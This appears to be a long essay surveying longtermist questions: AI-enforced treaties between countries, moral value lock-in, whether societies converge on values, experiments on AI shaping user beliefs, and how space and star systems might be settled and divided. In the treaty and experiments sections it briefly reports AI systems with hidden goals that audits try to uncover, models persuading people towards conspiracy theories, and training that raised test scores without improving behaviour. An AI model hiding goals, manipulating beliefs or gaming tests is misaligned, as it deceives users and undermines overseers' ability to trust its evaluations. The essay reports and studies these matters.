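Such a government also might not last. Hanson thinks that a government without competitors might decay, as firms and software do. It might then get steadily worse without falling, or collapse and let competition return. Assadi points out that a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

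### Could AI-enforced treaties do the same work?

Countries might be able to control the most dangerous kinds of competition without merging. In MacAskill's essay for Forethought, two countries agree on a treaty and give an AGI system the goal of enforcing it. They also ensure that every military and law-enforcement AI in both countries will obey it. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, and both sides might want it because it would spare them the losses of war.

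This would help bind future leaders, since a new president could not order the army to break the agreement. But each country would need a way to check the other's systems, and they might not be able to trust even a system they built together. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write harmless-looking software for checking whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Inspecting an AI system is harder, because its developers train it and cannot simply read its goals from its code. MacAskill says that checking would be possible in principle if researchers learned to understand such systems well enough. The recent audits for hidden goals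 suggest that inspectors would also need access to the systems' internal workings, which rival armies have strong reasons to refuse.

A treaty also has to include every power that could overtake the others. If ten powers agree to limit the copying of digital minds and an eleventh refuses, the eleventh may eventually outgrow them all. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, but this wouldn't deter a country that expected to gain control of most of the world's resources.

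If every power joined and none could ever leave, the treaty would itself be a kind of singleton. Its advantage is that it could be narrow, so a badly written treaty on digital minds could do permanent harm but would leave countries free to differ about everything else. Countries could also agree to renew the treaty periodically, which would let them correct mistakes but give it more chances to lapse. If they had to renew it every 50 years and had a 99% chance of succeeding each time, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting 10,000 years without a break. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 82%. Countries might be able to restore a lapsed treaty, unless competition had changed what they wanted in the meantime.

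### Which danger is greater

Competition between societies only corrects mistakes that make a society less competitive. This weakens the case for leaving societies to compete, which is that they can learn from one another and replace arrangements that fail. A country would fall behind if it gave its workers too much leisure, just as it would if it banned a useful technology. Early farmers lived worse than hunter-gatherers, but competition still spread farming.

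On the invented figures, a world without a global government has a 25% chance of having neither strong coordination nor a strong defensive advantage. If a world government were certain to prevent an evolutionary future, and its permanent failure would be just as bad, it would be the better choice only if its chance of failing permanently was below 25%. Allowing for the 60% chance that competition leads to an evolutionary future lowers that threshold to 15%. There has never been a world government, so there are no past cases for estimating how often one would fail.

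It is also unclear how much anyone can do. Assadi observes that if competition largely determines history, deliberate attempts to prevent an evolutionary future are less likely to work. People can more obviously influence the design of a world government, but helping to create one might mean helping to create a permanent tyranny. He thinks promoting coordination between countries may be more promising. Bostrom's argument about dangerous inventions likewise supports global institutions that need only enough power to settle the most dangerous conflicts.

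Narrow agreements therefore look like a better first step than a world government, which may never give up its power. A society that still has rival powers can create a stronger authority later, but competition may change people's values first. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era may be far off for space settlement, but for digital minds it could begin as soon as large numbers of them can copy themselves and compete for work.

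## Moral values that become fixed

Moral values could become permanent in a world where nobody rules alone. For example, a hundred independent countries could hold free elections while everybody in them is certain that some kinds of being don't matter. Governments would change and people would argue about taxes, but no one would ever reopen that question. MacAskill notes in his essay for Forethought that Finnveden and colleagues call this global value lock-in. It means that all powerful people and institutions end up with values from a much smaller set than before, and none is likely to adopt any from outside it.

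Competition could still break up such a consensus, unless the shared values did little harm to growth, or the countries had strong defences or enforceable treaties.

### How it could happen without a ruler

The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. Once people can choose the preferences of their children and their AI systems, they may pass on the views they already hold. If every family and company did this independently, the world's mix of values would stay roughly as it was when this choice became possible, including any mistakes that everybody shared.

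People may also learn to edit their own convictions. In MacAskill's examples, a religious zealot chooses to be unshakeably certain of a doctrine, and an extremist proves loyalty to a party by making that loyalty irrevocable. Ordinary people might face pressure to fix in themselves whatever views their community finds respectable. Some edits could include a desire to keep them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a certain teacher and to go on wanting to.

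Even if such edits were rare, they could add up, because people who made them would never change their minds again. Suppose everyone lived indefinitely, and each year one in a thousand of the people who were still open-minded fixed their values. After 1,000 years about 63% of people would have done so, and after 5,000 years more than 99% would.

Today's AI systems are a weaker mechanism for fixing values. They learn present-day views from people's writing and ratings, then repeat them to users. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that this could entrench unnoticed moral mistakes. A chatbot trained in the same way on the writing of 1700 would probably have defended slavery. The risk is greater if users stop thinking moral questions through and leave AI to form and uphold their beliefs, a habit described in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and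 Bhatt, 2026). But developers can retrain or replace a chatbot, so its influence would become permanent only if it lasted until people fixed their values in some firmer way.

### The case for acting now

In *Moral circle expansion* (2021), the sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis and the philosopher Eze Paez argue for trying to improve values by widening the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, ideally until it includes every being that can feel. They argue that beings outside the circle suffer serious harm and that the future could contain astronomical numbers of them. They also cite evidence that concern for one excluded group makes people more likely to care about others. If they are right, campaigns for farmed animals could help to protect digital minds later.

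This kind of progress may not happen by itself. Many excluded groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and arguing on their own behalf. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that the chickens people kill, some 200 million a day, cannot organise. Digital workers would not complain either if their designers had made them content to serve.

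MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that economic progress did not make abolition inevitable, and that slavery might never have been abolished without the campaign that Quakers began in the eighteenth century. If a change that large depended on one campaign, people today may be able to bring about others that would not otherwise occur.

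Historians disagree about the causes of abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were declining and its industrialists no longer needed them. If he was right, campaigners mattered less, and other industrial countries might well have turned against slavery too. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), traces the British campaign to the American Revolution, when opposing slavery became a way for Britons to defend their country's moral reputation.

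Drescher and Brown give good reasons to doubt that economic decline made abolition inevitable in 1807. But this isn't enough to support MacAskill's argument, because another movement might have succeeded in 1900 or 2000. Later abolitions elsewhere don't show whether one would have, since many countries acted under British pressure and so provide little independent evidence.

Bringing about a change that would have come later anyway can still have a permanent effect if values become fixed in the meantime. Suppose a campaign brings a moral improvement forward by 30 years. If there is a 1% chance each year that prevailing values become permanent, there is about a 26% chance that this happens during those 30 years, in which case the campaign makes a lasting difference. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000, the chance over 30 years is only 0.3%. So the case for acting now depends heavily on whether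 the technologies for fixing values arrive soon.

Research on cultural persistence suggests that some attitudes last for centuries even without such technology. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2012 that German towns whose inhabitants murdered Jews during the Black Death were more likely to see antisemitic violence in the 1920s. The link was weaker in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn reported in 2013 that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, which favoured male labour, hold less egalitarian views about women today. They found the pattern even among the children of immigrants, which suggests that families pass these views on.

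These results are less secure than they look, because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other and two unrelated features of a map can therefore appear to be linked. The economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 persistence studies in 2019 and found that randomly generated map patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did. Even if the German result is sound, six centuries is far less than the 7,400 years that Tarsney's space-settling model required on pessimistic assumptions.

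### Greaves and Tarsney's doubts

Greaves and Tarsney accept that the world might eventually settle into one of several stable moral outlooks, and that persuasion now might influence which one. But they point out that for thousands of years, enormous numbers of talented people have tried to change values and institutions in hundreds of competing directions. One more campaigner may achieve little, and opponents may cancel out any progress they make.

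They also see no clear mechanism that would make a cultural improvement last in the way that extinction does, and they think it nearly impossible to estimate the benefits of such work objectively. MacAskill has replied that deciding against it relies on equally soft probabilities. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that soft evidence may be a reason to stay close to the sceptical assumption that any one choice has only a tiny effect on the long-term future. For example, if an estimate's likely error is ten times as large as the range of effects that someone thought plausible beforehand, a standard statistical calculation gives the estimate only about 1% of the weight. This assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, though. Someone who already thought that a few actions had enormous effects would discount the estimate less.

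The point about crowding is strongest for old disputes, such as those between religions. Few people have firm views on what a society would owe to digital minds, so early arguments might have more influence on that question. Designed preferences, self-editing and AI-enforced laws partly answer the point about mechanisms, but they could preserve bad values as well as good ones. A campaigner has to change people's beliefs before somebody uses these methods, and the change must last until then. Greaves and Tarsney remain very uncertain about the whole approach, and nothing since has made the probabilities involved much easier to estimate.

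### Would free societies reach the same values anyway?

Efforts to shape values now would matter much less if free and informed societies were going to reach much the same values regardless, since those with bad values would correct them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, Forethought, 2026) reports that Bostrom mentions a similar idea, that many sufficiently good civilisations would move over time towards the best possible course.

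Convergence of moral values has to be very likely to defeat the case for acting now. Someone who thinks it 90% likely should divide the expected value of lasting moral change by about ten, which is a small adjustment compared with the other uncertainties.

Optimists can point out that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these things help with almost any aim, and that once everybody has plenty of them, people's aims may require different things. Someone who values only pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied desires might find that life almost empty. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after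 ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Prevailing views have become more liberal over the past few centuries, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. This is weak evidence of convergence on the truth, because modern people will naturally approve of a trend that led to their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations. Liberal societies may have happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, liberal values may suit an economy that needs educated workers, or trade may reward conformity. If liberal values spread because the economy needed educated workers, that gives no reason to expect the trend to continue once AI does the work. Pressure can also produce sincere agreement. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation forbidding it, and most Mormons now disapprove of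 the practice.

#### Moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If it is correct, people who inquire carefully might discover the same truths, as mathematicians do. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but they expect the true morality to seem strange and to demand things people don't want to do.

Whether people would then act on the moral truth depends partly on how moral belief affects motivation. If believing that something is wrong automatically makes people less willing to do it, they may avoid arguments that threaten their plans, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. MacAskill and Assadi add that people could commit their resources in advance, so that a later change of mind would make no difference. If people can believe that something is wrong and be no less willing to do it, they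 may learn the truth and ignore it. These replies show that realism doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They are less persuasive as a prediction that nearly everyone would resist the truth for millions of years, especially in an open society where a minority that accepted it could keep arguing.

If moral realism is false, each person might still aim for what they would want after ideal reflection. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) points out that someone who takes this view can worry about the future as much as a realist can. But there is less reason to expect people to agree. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure would have to decide which experiences are best and what sort of mind should have them. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, and the answers were independent, their chance of agreeing on all ten would be about 35%.

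How much this matters depends on how badly each disagreement damages the future. Groups that disagree might also bargain, as in the earlier example of wilderness and cities. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider bargaining a more likely route to a very good future than full agreement.

#### Reflection with the help of AI

Much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, and superintelligent advisers could correct these. They could also consider far more arguments than any philosopher has. But people might ask only for advice that takes their existing commitments for granted, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. They might also reject conclusions that would take them a million years of thought to understand. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining such conclusions to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

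AI reasoning can also reinforce the view it starts from. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this with forecasting questions, moral and political disputes from an online forum, and decisions about academic papers. The test relies on the rule that a rational person's present opinion alone shouldn't predict which way new evidence will move it. If reasoners who start at 70% confidence end at 80% on average, they should have started higher. A separate model scored each system's confidence at the beginning and end of its reasoning, and the study measured whether the starting score predicted the change. Many models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, tended to move further towards their starting view, and this was associated with less accurate answers where the truth was known. Newer systems may do better, but the finding shows that longer reasoning doesn't necessarily lead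 people with opposite starting points to agree.

Truth does not always win an argument either. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. So reflection with AI may help people converge on facts if developers build in the right constraints, but moral questions often have no agreed facts for a developer to enforce.

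Agreement between AI advisers would also be weak evidence that they are right. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices with human preferences about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. Models with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, were only about 21% closer to those preferences. At that rate, halving the distance would take nearly a thousand times as many parameters. Larger models also gave more predictable answers, perhaps because they reflect an average of the opinions in their training data. If so, they could all agree while sharing the moral mistakes of the present.

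#### What very rich people would do with their money

Another argument for convergence relies on economic growth. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more of them. MacAskill and Assadi write the preferences of such a person as

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar of *x* adds less to *f* than the one before, while each extra dollar of *y* adds about the same amount to *g*. The person spends on themselves until another dollar would do more for their moral aims, and then spends everything else on those. If that point comes at $1 million, somebody with $1 million gives nothing and somebody with $1 billion gives 99.9%. AI could make people so rich that even a weak wish to do good would control most of the world's resources.

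But other wishes can also be impossible to satisfy. Some people might want to live for as long as possible or collect galaxies as a hobby. Many might want to be the richest person alive, which only one of them can be. In the formula, the whole surplus goes to whichever wish an extra dollar advances most, and that wish need not be a moral one. Moral aims can also be mistaken. For example, a believer might fill the galaxy with temples.

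Billionaires' current giving offers the argument little support. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some may intend to give more later, and future people will be far richer, so the figure is only weak evidence.

Generous people might also grow richer over time, since someone who cares about future generations has a reason to save. But patient egoists and patient fanatics would save as well, and values might become fixed before the difference in savings had much effect.

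Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think all this rules out a good outcome. MacAskill once expected a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of the best feasible value. After considering arguments about convergence and compromise, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### Experiments on AI and fixed values

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems keep moral views from changing, and whether training could prevent this. ProgressGym was an early attempt. Qiu, Zhang and their colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to train two language models for each century, to represent people of the time. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions. They then gave AI systems three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later ones, and interacting with the historical models without holding back historical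 changes in values.

Some training methods followed each century's preferences, and others projected past changes forward. Neither approach was consistently better, and projecting the recent trend in a straight line never performed best. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Almost all the text was in English, and the historical models reflected the values of their centuries only to a limited extent. A deeper problem is that the scoring treats later values as progress. A method that scored well would predict where values were heading, and would help entrench a mistake if that direction was wrong.

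*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) later examined how AI models and their users influence one another. In it, a group of users tries to estimate some quantity, each with their own evidence. An AI model learns from what they tell it and reports their combined opinion back. The users treat this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said.

Suppose there are *n* users, the model gives each user's opinion a weight of *a*, and each user gives the model's opinion a weight of *b*, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If every user becomes slightly more confident, the model's confidence rises by *n* × *a* times as much, and each user takes back *b* times that rise. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the original increase by

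*n* × *a* × *b*

If the result is below 1, the feedback fades and the group finds the truth. If it is above 1, the feedback grows until it outweighs new evidence, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. But people may trust each member less as the group grows, and fact-checking or a model's independent abilities could also weaken the feedback.

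The same team then simulated 100 people discussing political and social questions with an AI authority that had access to all their opinions. On each of four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, simulated both the people and the authority, so some of the agreement may have come from the model's tendencies.

Evidence from real users was mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only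 two were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks, which could have narrowed the range of topics without narrowing the range of values.

Controlled experiments on people could separate these explanations, but those run so far have been short. For *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the model came mainly from repeated use and much less from personalisation. A five-day experiment is too short to show whether advice changes a person's values for life, let alone those of their descendants.

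Developers can use written principles to choose a model's values more deliberately. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a document that describes how they should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the company tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in one set of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases closely resembling the test raised the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

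Explaining principles therefore seems to shape behaviour more broadly than drilling examples. That makes it easier to spread good values through AI systems, but also the blind spots of whoever writes the document. The writers could instruct models to keep moral questions open, but models might not follow that instruction well. When He and colleagues told models to think critically and challenge their initial opinions, the models' reasoning still tended to reinforce those opinions.

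## Staying on Earth, or dividing up space

A civilisation with excellent values could still achieve little if it never left Earth. It might choose to stay, stop making progress, or collapse and never regain the technology to leave. Such a future could last for hundreds of millions of years and need not involve suffering, but it would rule out everything people's descendants might have done elsewhere.

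Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, estimated how many people various settings could support, and for how long. Greaves and MacAskill use the results to show how much depends on where civilisation lives:

| Setting | Duration in years | Lives per century | Total lives | Total if digital minds are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
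| Milky Way | 10 trillion | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Without digital minds, a civilisation that spread through the Milky Way would contain 10²² times as many lives in total as one that stayed on Earth. It would last ten million times longer, and the rest of the difference comes from having more room. Even if people on Earth survived for a billion years, there would be only 10¹⁷ lives.

For a total utilitarian, then, staying on Earth would be almost as bad as extinction. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it would count as an existential catastrophe in the usual broad sense, even if everyone were happy. Many people would find that absurd. MacAskill and Assadi, writing for Forethought, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who live freely and happily, at peace with each other and with nature. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this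 utopia for a 0.1% chance of reaching that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Someone who trusts that intuition may think there is a limit to how much value extra lives can add. A flourishing Earth might already be close to that limit, in which case settling space would matter mainly as insurance.

A choice to stay on Earth might not last, either, because everyone has to keep making it, and a single group that leaves could settle the galaxy. If there were a 1% chance each century that somebody left, civilisation would remain on Earth for only about 10,000 years on average. Staying becomes a persistent state if a government stops people from ever leaving, or if civilisation loses the ability to leave.

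Aliens might use the space that people left empty. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the cosmos, even if all life on Earth dies out. The loss from staying on Earth therefore depends partly on whether their civilisation would be worse than ours.

### Collapse and the next attempt

Arepo (2025) argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that a catastrophe which killed only some people could still keep their descendants on Earth for good. Every civilisation uses the most accessible resources first. It burns fossil fuels and scatters metals and phosphorus so widely that they become expensive to collect. Arepo compares this to a society that lives off a very tall apple tree and keeps inventing longer ladders. If that society collapses and has to start again with short ladders, the remaining fruit will be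 out of reach.

The argument concerns what Arepo and others call the time of perils, which begins when a civilisation can destroy itself and ends when it has spread beyond Earth. If the yearly risk of collapse is *r* and the period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through is

(1 − *r*)^*N*

Arepo starts the clock in 1945, with the first nuclear bombs, and takes 120 years as the shortest of three estimates for *N*. Eighty of those years have passed. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, our chance of getting through the other 40 is 96%, and with a risk of 1.6% it is 52%. A later civilisation would have to get through the whole period, and scarcer resources would make it longer. Arepo calls the multiplier "friction". These are the chances for the next civilisation after ours:

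| Yearly risk of collapse | Friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With a risk of 0.1% and friction of 16, one collapse cuts the chance of success from 96% to 15%, a loss about five-sixths as large as that from extinction. Arepo concludes that longtermists should work on preventing lesser catastrophes almost as urgently as on preventing extinction.

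These figures cover only one more attempt, but a civilisation that recovered once might recover again. If every collapse led to a recovery, and each made the next time of perils 1.4 times longer, the chance that some later civilisation eventually got through its time of perils would be over 99% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and about 9% at a yearly risk of 1.6%. In the first case, a collapse would do almost no harm to civilisation's long-term prospects. Arepo admits that friction is hard to estimate to within a factor of ten. The 120-year figure is no more certain, since it comes from doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony will take.

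Later civilisations might also have an easier start, because ours will have left refined metal lying around. Arepo replies that much of it would corrode within about 500 years, and that recycling loses some metal each time. Michael Dickens, commenting on the essay, makes a better objection: the apple tree shows why rebuilding would be hard, but a society that has rebuilt its tall ladders should be all right from then on. Arepo accepted that the parable needed fixing. MacAskill, whom Arepo quotes, gives at least a 95% chance of recovery from such a catastrophe with today's resources, and less than 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

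Arepo grants that the whole argument is irrelevant if AGI arrives within about a decade and either kills everyone or solves the remaining problems. The argument therefore matters most to people who expect neither outcome.

### Why faster growth is not enough

Greaves and Tarsney are unconvinced that faster economic growth would make up for the value lost through stagnation on Earth. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that faster growth could make people better off at every future time, which would add up to enormous value over millions of years. But beyond a certain point, extra income seems to add little to a person's welfare, and the Earth can support only so many people. Growth therefore leads towards a plateau. Faster growth reaches the plateau sooner without raising it, and the gain from arriving early is the same however long the plateau lasts.

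Growth might still affect which persistent state the world enters. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that it would shorten the time of perils, and Arepo adds that a shorter time of perils would use up fewer resources. Greaves and Tarsney think the effect could go either way. If the danger from AI depends on the values of the governments and companies that build it, and those values are improving, faster growth would leave less time for them to improve before AI arrives.

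### Galaxies moving out of reach

Every year, the expansion of the universe carries some distant galaxies beyond the reach of any ship that has yet to leave. Settling space sooner, unlike growing richer sooner, can therefore raise the plateau itself.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts about 10 billion galaxies within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord estimated that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, which would be about two galaxies, or 200 billion stars. A total utilitarian would see that as an enormous waste, but even a thousand-year delay would shrink the region by only one part in five million.

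Raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point is thus worth at least as much as starting 50 million years earlier. Bostrom also claims that this chance matters more than how soon settlement begins. Greaves and Tarsney say he gave only minimal argument for this, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

Proposals for speeding up space settlement include funding new kinds of engine, building test bases on the Moon and Mars, and lobbying governments to spend more on their space agencies. These projects have a lasting effect only if they change the date when ships leave for other galaxies. If AI systems will design the engines anyway, a better engine today might not bring that date forward. People could also try to make settlement more likely, for instance with films and books that portray it favourably or laws that let every country benefit. Greaves and Tarsney consider space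 settlement one of the few plausible longtermist aims other than reducing the risks from new technology.

### How hard settlement would be

Settling other galaxies may take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that launching probes to the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's output. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree from soil, air and sunlight, they supposed that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their upper limit for such a machine was 500 tons, based on a cautious 1980 design.

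Fixed launchers powered by sunlight would do the accelerating, so each probe would have to carry fuel only for slowing down. The weight of this fuel limits the speed:

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket used to slow down | Launch weight of each probe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms |

Stopping the same 30-gram machine from 99% of light speed with fusion would take a rocket of more than a billion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg say their efficiency figure for fission may be their least cautious assumption, though they ignored several other ways of braking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an even lower energy estimate, with less than a minute of the Sun's output needed to accelerate ten billion 1-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed. At that speed, most reachable galaxies would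 be 30 billion years away.

Technology is an obstacle as well as energy. A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future* compares the gap between today's research and a self-replicating space factory to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Rapid progress in AI could close that gap sooner than the comparison suggests, but nobody has built a self-replicating factory, even on Earth. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also cautions that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could dramatically change the outlook.

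The lack of any sign of other civilisations is another reason for doubt. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached ours by now. Perhaps there are none because intelligent life is extremely rare, but perhaps civilisations usually destroy themselves or decide not to expand, and ours will do the same. The puzzle doesn't depend on one design of probe. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping that leaves out the technology, since guesses about advanced technology tend to age badly. The model uses only how often galaxies produce settlers, how fast the settlers spread and when they start.

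### Would the first owners keep their stars?

If people do leave Earth, whoever reaches a star first might own it for as long as it shines, provided that defending a star system is much easier than conquering it. MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that the original division of the stars could then last indefinitely. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but later ownership would still depend heavily on who started with what.

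In *War in space*, a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explains AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. An attacker with a giant laser sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. The laser can hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course at random. A projectile can steer towards a moving target, but at 90% of light speed it gives an alert defender over 250,000 years' warning, and the defender only has to nudge it off course. Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage.

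Neighbouring stars are much closer together than galaxies, so distance protects them less. If two systems are four light years apart, a laser's targeting information is only eight years old when the beam arrives, and a projectile at 90% of light speed gives about five months' warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers an argument that also applies at this scale. The owner of a star system could surround it with dust, which would destroy almost anything arriving at close to the speed of light. But the paper identifies no standard study of the question.

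A defender also has to be ready, and Wiblin points out that a young civilisation clustered around a few planets is extremely vulnerable. Safety may mean giving up the most efficient structures, because they can't dodge attacks. Near Earth, attackers may even have the advantage. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking them favour whoever strikes first. So the first company to claim an asteroid might lose it, even if the first settlers of a distant star would keep their claim.

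### Three ways to share out the stars

The rule for dividing up the stars would decide which kind of present-day power became permanent. Imagine that three groups want 1,000 star systems. Group A has 60% of the launchers, 40% of the money and 10% of the people. Group B has 30%, 50% and 20%, and group C has 10%, 10% and 70%. If each group launches all it can, or bids all it has, they end up with these holdings:

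| Group | First come, first served | Auction | Equal share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 700 |

The first column probably understates A's advantage. Probes that copy themselves don't need many launchers, so a group that was ready a few years before the others might take all 1,000. Russia is a milder precedent. Its territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, helped by better weapons, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that this territory still makes it powerful. In a race in space, one country could gain a similar advantage without fighting the others or taking anything from them, if it built so much industry on asteroids and around the Sun that it dwarfed everyone else.

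An auction avoids the race but favours whoever is richest when it is held. The organisers could share the proceeds equally, which would give C most of the money, but C might spend it within a generation while A and B kept the stars for billions of years. Equal shares of space seem fairer, but someone has to decide who counts. If digital minds count as people, a group could increase its share by copying as many as possible before the census.

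Which rule is best depends on what the groups are like. If A would fill its systems with flourishing lives and C would fill its own with misery, equal shares would produce the worst future of the three, but the best if the two groups' characters were reversed. Anyone choosing a rule to improve the long run must therefore guess how each group's descendants will behave. When nobody can tell, spreading ownership widely is safer, because it prevents one bad owner from controlling everything and allows owners to bargain with each other.

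### Ways the first division could come undone

Faster ships launched later might overtake earlier ones. Suppose one group sends a ship at 50% of light speed, and a rival launches one at 99% a hundred years later. The first ship still reaches every star within about 100 light years before the rival, but is overtaken on longer journeys. A ship that travels at 99% of light speed is much harder to overtake, because nothing can outrun light. With a head start of one year, it would be first to everything within 99 light years, even against ships that travel at almost the speed of light. A thousand years would be enough for nearly the whole Milky Way, and about 25,000 years for the Andromeda galaxy. Early launches could therefore settle who owns our own galaxy, though other galaxies might still go to whoever has the fastest ships.

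Settlements' values might also diverge. A message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so nobody on Earth could supervise a distant colony. If colonies' values changed at random, it would soon be hard to predict from the original shares how anyone would use the stars, and competition might favour the colonies that spread fastest. MacAskill imagines each probe carrying an AGI that builds an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The stored and regularly reset minds that Finnveden and colleagues describe could keep such colonies faithful to their founders' values. If that technology failed, those values might be lost even if the borders lasted.

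### Bans, agreements and existing law

MacAskill and Assadi suggest an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources, and clauses that make major space treaties expire unless countries renew them. A ban would give people time to work out who should own the stars and what to do with them, and even a thousand-year delay would lose only one part in five million of the reachable galaxies.

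Enforcing it would be harder. A group that wanted to send probes everywhere would need vast solar collectors in space, where far more energy is available: the Sun emits more in ten seconds than the Earth receives in 600 years. Its rivals could see those collectors. But one self-copying probe might be enough to start settling the galaxy, and accelerating a kilogram to 99% of light speed takes about two days' worth of the world's present electricity, ignoring losses.

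Agreements would be easier to reach before anybody was close to launching. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if a grab for space resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

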